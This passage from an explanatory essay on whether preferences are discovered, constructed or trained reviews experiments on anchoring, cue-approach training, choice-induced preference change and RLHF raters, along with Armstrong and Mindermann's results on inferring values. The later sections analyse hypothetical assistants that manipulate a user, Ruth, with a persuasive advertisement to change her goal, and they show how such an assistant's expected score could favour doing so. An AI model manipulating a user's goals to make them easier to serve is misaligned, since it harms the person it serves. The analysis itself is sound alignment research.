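Most people in the longer version had stopped exploring by the end, with 86 percent buying nothing new in the last three rounds. On average, they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points. This happened because people who expect too much of a fruit buy it and discover their mistake, while those who expect too little never try it. Ruth's low opinion of the office tea lasted for the same reason.

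People were also less likely to try a fruit that was rarely on sale or that appeared beside more attractive ones. Whoever controls which options are offered can therefore keep people from discovering one without forbidding it.

The losses were small, partly because no fruit was worth much more than bread. Not all of them came from failing to discover a fruit. In 21 percent of choices, people bought one fruit when they already knew that another on sale was worth more. Delaney and colleagues expect bigger problems with choices like jobs and houses, which people can't easily sample.

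*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In the model, people never learn some of their preferences because trying something new means giving up something else. Their choices eventually become stable but may not match their true preferences.

However, the participants did not eat any food. The researchers assigned the values in advance, so each person had a θ to discover. The experiment shows how people can fail to discover tastes that already exist, but not whether they have such tastes for real food, music or jobs.

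### Tastes waiting to be found

Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. According to this *discovered preference hypothesis*, they may choose inconsistently when a situation is unfamiliar. If he is right, an assistant that always serves Ruth coffee with a biscuit affects only what she believes about her tastes.

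Some evidence supports this. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. The Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in such choices, became less common when people saw the results of their choices, but not when they chose without feedback. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, list several experiments in which choices became more consistent with experience, though they call the overall evidence mixed. But choices would also become more consistent if people made up a preference early on and then stuck to it.

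Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend fixed tastes in another way. They argue that a person basically wants appreciation of music rather than music itself, and that she produces it by combining time with skill. They call this skill "consumption capital", and listening builds it up. Suppose an hour of jazz at first gives Ruth 2 units of appreciation and an hour of pop gives her 4. After a hundred hours of jazz, she hears more in it, and an hour gives her 6. She now chooses jazz, although a unit of appreciation is worth the same to her as before.

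The two theories differ on whether Ruth used to be wrong about jazz. In Plott's theory, if she now prefers jazz and has learned nothing new about the music except how much she likes it, she was wrong about it before. In Stigler and Becker's, she may have been right both times, since jazz gave her little then and gives her a lot now. In that case, an assistant that played her nothing but jazz would have changed more than her beliefs, because she would now enjoy each hour more. As with the metallic tea, whether θ has changed depends on whether the outcome is described as an hour of jazz, which is now worth more to her, or as a unit of appreciation, which is not.

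An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker merely relabel changes of taste as changes in consumption capital. The objection is strong if the only evidence of Ruth's new skill is that she enjoys jazz more. It is weaker if the skill can be measured separately. If practice has also made her better at telling two performances apart, the theory explains something. If she enjoys jazz more but hears no more in it than before, "her tastes changed" is the simpler description.

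### Preferences made by asking

In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues instead that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. He quotes a comparison with a baseball umpire who thinks a pitch is nothing until he calls it. A constructed preference did not exist before the question, and it depends on how the question was asked.

His main evidence is the *preference reversal*. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their studies in a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets like this one:

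- The safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer one priced the riskier one higher. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the amounts of money at stake. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like dinners and movie passes instead of cash. When a person chooses one bet but prices the other higher, it is unclear which response reveals what they want.

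In 1979, long before Plott proposed his hypothesis, he and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit the finding. They used real incentives and controlled for a long list of possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who lose money whenever their answers conflict have a reason to make them agree, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. The result therefore doesn't settle whether people finally worked out what they wanted, which is how defenders of discovered preferences can explain it.

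### Coherent but arbitrary

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people who have just had an experience can say what it is worth to them. They had 132 people listen to an unpleasant, high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Such a number is called an *anchor* because it tends to pull later answers toward it. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

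People who had heard the low anchor asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had heard the high anchor asked for 60. Both groups were *coherent*, asking for more money for longer sounds. But their starting points were arbitrary, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds. People with the high anchor asked for more, so they listened to fewer sounds and earned less.

The anchor might have seemed like a hint about how bad the sound was, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 90 other people, longer sounds and anchors taken from people's own social security numbers. Those with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76.

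In another experiment, groups of six to eight people competed in auctions to be paid for listening to sounds. Bids within each group converged, as they would if the group were discovering the right price, but groups given different anchors converged on different prices. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in groups with a one-dollar anchor.

Della Lena and colleagues point out that their model can produce some of the shifting and inconsistent valuations that psychologists attribute to constructed preferences. Ruth's opinion of biscuits rose after a plain coffee, which would puzzle anyone who didn't know her history, but she reasoned correctly from her evidence. The model can't explain the effect of the social security numbers, because those numbers carry no information about how unpleasant a sound is.

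A defender of fixed tastes can instead argue that the anchors changed people's prices without changing what they liked. After naming their prices, the 90 people ranked eleven annoyances, including the sound, missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on where they ranked the sound. In another experiment, with 44 people, the anchors did not significantly affect whether people chose the sound or a painful squeeze of the finger, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. On this reading, people knew how much they disliked the sound but had no settled way to put a price on it.

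One of the six experiments counts against this reading because it involved no money. Fifty-nine people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the sound. The researchers first asked one group whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of the mixture or listen to the sound for one minute. They asked the other group the same question, but with three minutes of the sound. Both groups then made a series of choices between different amounts of each. To avoid the drink, the one-minute group would listen for up to 82 seconds on average, and the three-minute group for up to 162 seconds.

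This comes close to a change in a basic preference, because people were trading one experience against another and had sampled both. Beliefs could still explain it. Nobody had yet drunk a whole cup or heard three minutes of the sound, so the first question may have affected how bad people expected the larger amounts to be. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If so, a longer sample might not have helped them decide.

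### What happens after the first choice

Perhaps people construct a preference once and then keep it. Ariely and colleagues tested this by playing people three different sounds, each with its own anchor. One group got anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other got them in reverse. If people treated anchors as information, the order should not have mattered by the last sound, because both groups had heard the same three numbers. But for that sound, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The first anchor had more influence than the most recent one, even though it had come with a different sound.

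However, *Does choice change preferences* found no effect of merely choosing something on later preferences, in a large online experiment with real payments that effectively randomized people's first choices. This is evidence against the idea that a year of ordering coffee could make Ruth fonder of it simply because she chose it. But the experiment used lotteries with monetary prizes, which leave less room for new tastes than coffee does, and it tested the effect of choosing, not of drinking something every day.

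Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that they say most researchers hold. In this view, people construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them, and those preferences become more stable with experience. If this is right, steering has the most influence on newcomers, and Ruth's first week at the office matters more than her second year.

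The middle position also makes it harder to say what the assistant took from her when it served her spoiled tea. If she already had a taste for good tea, she has been missing something she would have liked, and a few good cups would show her that. If she had no settled taste yet, those cups would partly create one, and the taste she ended up with might depend on whether she drank them in her first week or after a year of coffee.

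## Training people to choose or answer differently

If people partly form their tastes as they go along, someone might be able to change Ruth's tastes without controlling what she drinks. Psychologists have a training procedure that may do this. It gives people no information about a set of snacks, yet afterwards they choose some of the snacks more often, and its developers believe it changes how much people value them. Computer scientists have also trained people to choose differently, but believe that what these people valued stayed the same. In both cases the main evidence is a change in people's choices.

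### Pressing a button for a snack

The psychologists' procedure is *cue-approach training*. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism* (Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2018) reports ten experiments on it with 255 people. In the snack experiments, hungry participants first bid for 60 snacks in an auction where honest bidding was the best strategy. They then watched pictures of the snacks for 40 minutes, one second per picture. With about a third of the pictures, a signal came roughly three quarters of a second after the picture appeared, and participants had to press a button before the picture vanished. The signal always came with the same snacks, but nobody told participants this in advance, and they earned nothing for pressing the button.

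Finally, people chose between pairs of snacks they had valued about equally, one trained and one untrained, knowing that they would receive their choice from one pair. If the training had no effect, they should choose the trained snack half the time. Salomon and colleagues used the same method with faces, photographs and fractals (abstract computer-generated images). These are the results of the six experiments with the longer version of the training:

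| What people chose between | Trained item chosen, well-liked pairs | Trained item chosen, less-liked pairs | The same choices later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, visual signal | 61.7% | 55.6% | 56.9% and 53.2% after two months |
| Snacks, unpleasant sound as signal | 58.4% | 61.2% | 59.4% and 59.0% after two months |
| Faces | 69.8% | 68.5% | 66.8% and 62.1% after one month |
| Fractals | 62.0% | 66.9% | 60.8% and 60.8% after six months |
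| Pleasant photographs | 61.5% | 66.7% | not tested |
| Unpleasant photographs | 55.8% | 53.3% | not tested |

The results for unpleasant photographs did not differ significantly from chance, and neither did the result for less-liked snacks with the visual signal. An earlier experiment with faces had found little effect.

A modest change in value could produce these figures, because the items in each pair started out nearly equal. If people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, a difference of 0.05 on Ruth's scale leads them to choose the better option 62 percent of the time. But Salomon and colleagues cite a study in which the training also made people more likely to choose a snack they had valued less over one they had valued more.

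Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*, followed people for about a year after a single session. The signal was two asterisks for one group of 56 people and an amount of money they might win for another group of 51. Both groups favored the trained snacks at first, choosing them about 55 percent of the time. A year later the asterisk group still chose them about 57 percent of the time, but only 15 of the 56 people remained. The money group's preference had disappeared after a month, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only at that session.

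People may also have repeated their earlier choices from memory. In Salomon and colleagues' follow-ups, people chose a trained item in 75 to 82 percent of later trials if they had chosen it both times in the first session, and in 24 to 35 percent if they had rejected it both times. But a lasting preference would produce the same pattern. Itzkovitch and colleagues' results count against memory as the whole explanation, because their money group made the same kind of choices in the first session and then lost the preference.

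### Attention, memory or taste

The training may only draw people's eyes to some of the snacks. In a common model of choice, people give full weight to the option they are looking at and less to the other. Suppose two snacks are each worth 0.6 to Ruth, and she counts the one she isn't looking at as worth half that. If she spends 60 percent of her looking time on the trained snack, its average weighted value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the other. At β = 10, she chooses it 65 percent of the time, although she likes both snacks as much as before.

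Eye-tracking gives this explanation some support. In the first cue-approach experiments, published in 2014, people spent 32 percent of the decision time looking at trained snacks that they went on to reject, compared with 28 percent for untrained snacks that they rejected. But gaze is an imperfect guide to what causes a choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* found that models in which attention acts only while people are deciding could not reproduce people's gaze patterns. People may look longer at an option partly because they have already decided to take it, but that can't easily explain the extra time they spent looking at trained snacks that they rejected.

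The simple attention model also predicts that the effect of training depends on how much the options are worth. If the snacks are worth only 0.2 each, the same gaze leads Ruth to choose the trained one 55 percent of the time. If the options are unpleasant, at −0.6 each, extra attention should put her off, and she should choose the trained one only 35 percent of the time. Consistent with the model, early snack experiments found larger effects for well-liked snacks. But Salomon and colleagues found larger effects for the fractals and pleasant photographs that people liked less, and no sign that training put people off the unpleasant ones. Attention may well contribute, but it doesn't seem to work just by magnifying the value an option already has.

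Pressing the button also matters. In the 2014 experiments, the effect disappeared when people heard the tone without having to press. According to Salomon and colleagues, other experiments found no effect when people pressed without a signal, or when the signal came so early that they had a full second to respond. *Mechanisms of choice behavior shift using cue-approach training* found that the effect survived when people chose with their eyes, so the training does more than teach a hand movement. The paper attributes the effect to heightened attention at the moments when people have to act.

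Another possibility is that pressing the button in time is slightly satisfying in itself. Itzkovitch and colleagues suggest that this kind of internal reward may make the preference last. If so, people may credit the snack with a pleasure that came from the task, much as Ruth could credit her coffee with the pleasure of a break. Their value estimate, q, would be mistaken, and the snack would taste the same as before. Memory might also contribute, for instance if trained snacks come to mind more easily, but *Spacing of cue-approach training leads to better maintenance of behavioral change* says its specific role remains unknown.

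*Is ventromedial prefrontal cortex critical for behavior change without external reinforcement?* tested patients with damage to this brain region, whose activity tracks how much people value their options. The patients did the button task as quickly and accurately as a comparison group, but chose trained snacks only 50 percent of the time, against 59 percent in the comparison group. This suggests that the effect relies on the same brain processes people ordinarily use to value options. But a signal that guides choice may represent how good Ruth expects a snack to be, so it can't show that she would enjoy the snack more.

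The auction bids are closer to a measure of value than the choices are. When people in the 2014 experiments bid again at the end, their bids for well-liked snacks had fallen overall, but by 12 cents less for the trained ones. In a separate group that bid again after training without first choosing between snacks, the training had no significant effect on bids. The comparison between the groups was inconclusive, but people's own choices may have affected the bids.

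None of these measures shows how much people enjoy eating the snack, which is what θ describes. An experimenter could test this by asking people to taste and rate trained and untrained snacks. With faces and fractals, the effect is already harder to explain through beliefs, because people see the whole picture when they choose and have nothing left to discover about it.

### Liking what one has chosen

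The idea that choosing something makes people like it more goes back to a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. In this design, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good and ease the discomfort by adjusting their preferences.

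In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that this design can produce the effect even if nobody's preferences change. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why. Suppose Ruth's true liking is 6.5 for one poster and 7.5 for another, and that her ratings vary a little around these values. One day she happens to give both a 7. Asked to choose, she takes the second poster because she really does like it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6.5 and 7.5. The usual measure of the effect is then

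(7.5 − 7) − (6.5 − 7) = 1

The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed, but the result looks like a one-point change. Even if she picked the poster she likes more only 80 percent of the time, the average apparent change would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.

Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose preferences never changed and found the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, with a large apparent change in preferences after difficult choices and almost none after easy ones. The old evidence that hard choices change preferences more therefore has another explanation. When two items are rated equally, the choice between them adds more information about existing preferences than an easy choice does.

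Researchers have since found ways around the problem. Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings also seemed to move toward the item they later chose, although a choice can't affect ratings that came before it. Chen and Risen therefore tested whether the change was larger when the choice came after the first rating and before the second. In their first study it wasn't. In a second, which made the choice more important to people, it was larger, but the difference was only marginally significant.

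Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about existing preferences. Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. In another experiment, researchers secretly swapped photographs so that people thought they had chosen a face they had rejected. The participants later chose that face more often and rated it more attractive.

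Izuma and Murayama combined four measurements that avoided the selection problem and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (d = 0.26). An earlier review of studies with the traditional design had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence that selective publication explained it. So the effect seems real, though smaller than psychologists once thought.

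*Does choice change preferences* found no effect in a large lottery experiment, but the design may have left out the conditions that cause it. To control people's first choices without deceiving them, the researchers paired each target lottery with one that was obviously better or worse. Nobody had to give up anything good, so there was little dissonance to ease. The researchers also fully described the lotteries' odds and prizes, so people did not need to infer what they wanted from their past choices.

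That second point matters because people may infer their tastes from their own behavior, so choosing can change what they say they like without changing what they would enjoy. In an example from the same paper, a shopper isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo, but she remembers buying it before and infers that she must. She may have forgotten that it was on sale. This would be a change in q, because she now has a false belief about what she likes. The same kind of inference could explain the vacation ratings, since people were predicting how much they would enjoy each place. It could also explain part of the cue-approach effect, if people treat their own button presses as a sign that they want the snack.

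### Turning a score into an answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems, people compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. The algorithm has to assume a rule for how people turn rewards into answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow this rule. They say their approach is not meant to change the person's underlying reward function.

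Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. Each ordinary move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Two rules for comparing routes are:

- *Partial return*: add up the points earned along the route, Σr.
- *Regret*: measure how much the route gave up compared with the best possible driving. This is V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)], where V* is the most the van can still earn from a given square.

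Suppose the van is five moves from its destination. One route goes straight toward it for three moves and earns −3. The van can still finish with 46 points, the best possible total, so the regret is 0. The other route goes the wrong way over three coins and earns 0, since each coin makes up for the point lost on each move. The van can now finish with 45 points at most, so the regret is 1. In both models, the chance of preferring a route is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its advantage over the other route. People should therefore prefer the coin route 95 percent of the time under the partial return model, but the direct route 73 percent of the time under the regret model.

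Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward one rule or the other. The first showed people each route's points or regret during the comparison, without telling them to use the number. The second taught people to calculate the number and gave them practice with feedback. A follow-up taught people the rule on the van game, then tested them on a space game with different rewards. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another.

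The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

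All the increases are statistically significant, and the two small decreases are not. Without intervention, people's answers already fit regret better than partial return, so the fit to regret had less room to improve. People who learned the regret rule and then a new game also found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation than those who had learned to add up points.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge a route by both the points it earned and where it happened to end up. Instead, the question significantly shifted answers toward regret, a measure based on the decisions and not on luck.

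In most cases, the reward functions the algorithm learned from answers influenced by the interventions led to near-optimal driving more often than those it learned from ordinary answers. One exception was training people to use partial return, which made the results worse even though people followed the rule.

### A reward that comes with the instructions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give good evidence that their training changed how people turned points into answers, which is part of the policy, φ. They consider whether it only taught people the van's rewards more thoroughly, which should have made the answers fit *both* rules better. But each intervention mostly improved the fit to its own rule, and people trained in partial return gave answers that fitted regret worse than untrained people's did.

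The researchers' exclusions complicate this result a little. They removed people who did badly on a final comprehension test or who preferred a route that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of the 19 people in the untrained group but only 1 of the 11 who learned the regret rule. The difference may be chance with numbers this small, but the regret training may also have helped people understand the game. If so, some of the improvement came from better knowledge of the rewards.

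The trained groups also answered a different question from the untrained group. People who had learned partial return were asked "which path has the highest score so far?", which they could answer correctly without expressing a preference. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who had learned regret averaged 6.3. Many of the first group were apparently applying a rule that they only partly accepted. This supports the claim that the training didn't change their own view of a good route, but it also means that "influencing preferences" overstates what happened.

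Because the researchers wrote the reward function, they could compare every answer with it, as one can check an opponent-shaping learner's behavior against its payoff formula. The cue-approach researchers had no such formula for the value of a snack. They measured it through bids and choices, which the training might affect without changing how much people enjoy the snack. An experimenter could partly address this by running cue-approach training on tokens with known cash values. If people gave up money to get the trained tokens, the training would have changed something other than their knowledge of what the tokens were worth.

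But the van's points are part of the game, and participants received a flat fee. The reward table leaves out whatever they themselves cared about, such as the money, finishing quickly or doing the job well. The reward function stays fixed because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure everything against that table. This makes the claim easy to defend for the van's rewards, but it doesn't show that similar training would leave a person's own values unchanged.

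People who compare a chatbot's answers usually use their own values, and no one has a record of those values. People's choices can also change even when their values don't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they considered desirable.

Suppose Ruth spends months judging advice by its "immediate outcomes". At first she may only be answering the question she was asked, just as people choose a different cake when they attend to sweetness. Returning to her old answers as soon as someone asks which advice she prefers could show this. If she keeps giving the new answers, starts to live by the advice, and is happier with the results, the training may have changed her values. The same change in the van's drivers would not have affected the analysis, because the destination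 would still have been worth 50 points.

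## Whether behavior can show which one changed

The tests suggested so far for soup, buttons, snacks and advice all observe more behavior and infer the preferences and beliefs behind it. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn human values, argues that no amount of behavior is enough unless the observer also assumes something about how people make mistakes.

### One pattern, three readings

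In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong modifies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot serves a person and only the person knows the goal. One of the robot's possible first moves is manipulative, such as a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the robot makes this move, the person pursues goal B from then on. Otherwise, they pursue goal A. The robot knows the person well enough to predict both outcomes.

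In the office, the manipulative move could be a very persuasive coffee advertisement on Ruth's first morning. If she sees it, she orders coffee every day afterwards. If she doesn't, she orders tea. Three readings fit this pattern equally well:

- Her goal is tea throughout, and the advertisement makes her pursue it badly.
- Her goal was tea, and the advertisement changed it to coffee.
- She has always had one goal, which is to drink tea if she hasn't seen the advertisement and coffee if she has.

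An assistant built to help her should act differently depending on the reading. Say the kettle works on six days in ten and the coffee machine on nine, and a day scores one point if Ruth gets the drink that is her goal:

| Reading | Average score without the advertisement | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, induced error | 0.6 | 0 |
| Changed goal, each day scored by that day's goal | 0.6 | 0.9 |
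| One goal that depends on history | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Armstrong has three objections to the third reading, which looks harmless because the assistant never chooses Ruth's goal and only finds out which half of it applies. First, the reading is false, because Ruth knows her goal is tea. Second, the assistant does choose in practice, because it will show the advertisement whenever coffee is easier to supply. Third, Ruth's behavior doesn't show how much one half of the goal is worth compared with the other. If a successful coffee day were worth only half a point, she would still order coffee after the advertisement, but showing it would score 0.45, so the assistant wouldn't show it.

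A designer could use this freedom to rescale the two halves until the assistant gained nothing from the advertisement. But the designer would first have to recognize the goal as a compound, and the mathematics gives no way to tell. Suppose C is Ruth's conditional goal, which is tea if she hasn't seen the advertisement and coffee if she has, and D is the reverse. Then "tea" is also a compound, since it equals C if she hasn't seen the advertisement and D if she has. Telling the assistant to avoid manipulative moves wouldn't help either, because an assistant that could recognize them would already have the right reading.

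### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation, so it is a candidate for θ. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains everything else about the person, including beliefs, habits and biases, so it combines q, φ and L. A pair (p, R) fits a person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

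Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's full policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including when someone has drugged or deceived them. Further experiments on the person's behavior can't help, because the observer can already predict the results.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. For example, a planner that outputs π for every reward function does this.

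A more troubling case needs only two minus signs. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose good tea is worth 0.8 to Ruth and good coffee 0.6, and she always picks the drink she likes more, so she orders tea. A second Ruth, for whom tea is worth −0.8 and coffee −0.6, always picks the drink she likes less, so she orders tea too. Although they have opposite preferences, no one could tell them apart by observing their choices.

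The Boltzmann rule, the usual model of choice, has this problem because we can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from a person's choices. Reversing the sign of both leaves behavior unchanged. If Ruth orders coffee rather than tea 98 percent of the time, the product is about 3.9. β could be 10 and coffee worth 0.39 more to her than tea, or β could be −10 and coffee worth 0.39 less, in which case she usually chooses the drink she values less. Researchers rule out the second case by assuming that β is positive.

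An assistant that can't exclude any reward function risks serving the person very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible loss. If drinks are worth between −1 and 1, an assistant that always brings tea could leave Ruth 2 points worse off per cup than the best drink would, and one that chooses by coin toss could still leave her 1 point worse off on average.

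### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this helps by measuring simplicity as *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Three absurd accounts of Ruth turn out to be very simple:

| Account | Planner | Reward function |
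|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing and just behaves as she does | always produces π | 0 for everything |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| She wants to avoid what she does and always fails | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |

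Each account can be written as a program for Ruth's behavior plus a few extra lines. No account that fits her behavior can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function has to produce that behavior.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of Ruth's choices are mistakes and how large they are. In the experiment with unpleasant sounds, people with high social security numbers asked for more money, and the account would have to say how much of the extra money was a mistake and whether that amount was the same for everyone. Judgments about this differ between cultures and between individuals. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox and found that they disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the answer depends on who is judging,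 Ruth's behavior doesn't contain it, and the program has to store it separately.

Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove this last part and call it a conjecture. But the problem of R and −R doesn't depend on it, since two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length.

Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct account of Ruth is the single symbol 0, but they would need to know the correct account already. Other proposals change how simplicity is measured. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each absurd account has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude these three accounts but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ruth wants nothing in the morning and, in the afternoon,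 wants to do exactly what she does.

Choosing the simplest explanation could even favor the wrong account of a manipulated person's preferences. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that forcibly injects someone with heroin. "This person wants opioids" is much simpler than any accurate description of what the person wanted before.

### What behavior can exclude

Behavior still counts for something. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their method to a person whose behavior someone else has overridden. For Ruth and the advertisement, there are four combinations:

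| | Her goal is still tea | Her goal is now coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She still pursues her goal well | does not fit, because she would order tea | fits |
| She no longer pursues her goal | fits | fits, but only by coincidence |

Her switch to coffee therefore shows that her goal changed, her pursuit of it changed, or both. The bottom right case is odd because the advertisement replaced her goal and stopped her from pursuing any goal, yet she happens to order the right drink.

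An assistant that stays unsure which of these is true can still end up manipulating Ruth. Suppose it believes that, after any manipulation, there is a 99 percent chance that her old goal is still her real one and a 1 percent chance that the new goal has replaced it. Leaving her alone scores 0.6. The assistant then finds a new goal that it could satisfy perfectly every day while still scoring 0.597 by her old goal. Manipulating her has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.597 = 0.601. Even a very small probability that the new goal is real can be enough, because the assistant chooses that goal.

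### What has to be added

To get any further, an observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them.

The most common assumption is that people pursue their goals fairly well, with random slips. This rules out −R. But many human errors are systematic, and an observer who expects only random ones will conclude that people want the results of their mistakes. Evans and colleagues therefore specify particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a near-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent.

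A more ambitious idea is to treat apparent errors as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult to do, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false.

Examining how someone reached a decision can also help show what they wanted. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand will take the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program,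 examining its code could show whether it had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

Even then, a variable named "chance of winning" has to mean what its name suggests. Brain signals have no labels, so someone has to decide what a signal represents before using it as evidence of what a person wants.

Readers of Armstrong's post offered two replies. The first was that the cooperative model is too simple because it leaves out a hidden mental state that the robot's actions can affect. Adding such a state would let the model represent manipulation, but the robot would still have to infer the state from behavior. The second was that the criticism is correct but probably not serious, because it is unclear how an AI could be expected to work out what people want if they can't do so themselves.

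A stronger reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Their answer is fair, but it also makes the theorem less alarming, because if nearly everyone assumes that people seldom aim for what they most dislike, designers can give a machine the same assumption.

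Distinguishing beliefs from tastes requires assumptions that are easier to dispute. If Ruth goes back to tea after a few good cups, we can conclude that she had been wrong about tea only if we assume that the cups didn't create her taste for it. Outcome devaluation likewise assumes that the experimenter made the reward worthless to the person, and the dispute over saving snacks for later was about whether that had happened.

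### One equation for beliefs and goals

Engineers who build robots to influence people have to make such assumptions before they can fit a model. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe a person by an internal model that changes with experience. They write it as θ, but z is safer here, because it need not be a taste:

z_(t+1) = f(z₀, x₀ … x_(t+1), u₀ … u_t)

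Here x is the state of the world at each moment, u is the person's action, and f is the way the person learns. Depending on the task, z can be the person's beliefs about how a robot arm moves, where they want to move it, or the weights they give to different ways of getting it there. The equation is the same in all three cases. A neural network learns f from recordings of people doing the task, by finding the changes in z that make their actions most probable.

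This works only if the researchers decide beforehand what z stands for. Someone who steers the arm to the left of a cup may believe the arm drifts to the right, or may want it to end up on the left. The researchers can infer either the belief or the goal if they know the other.

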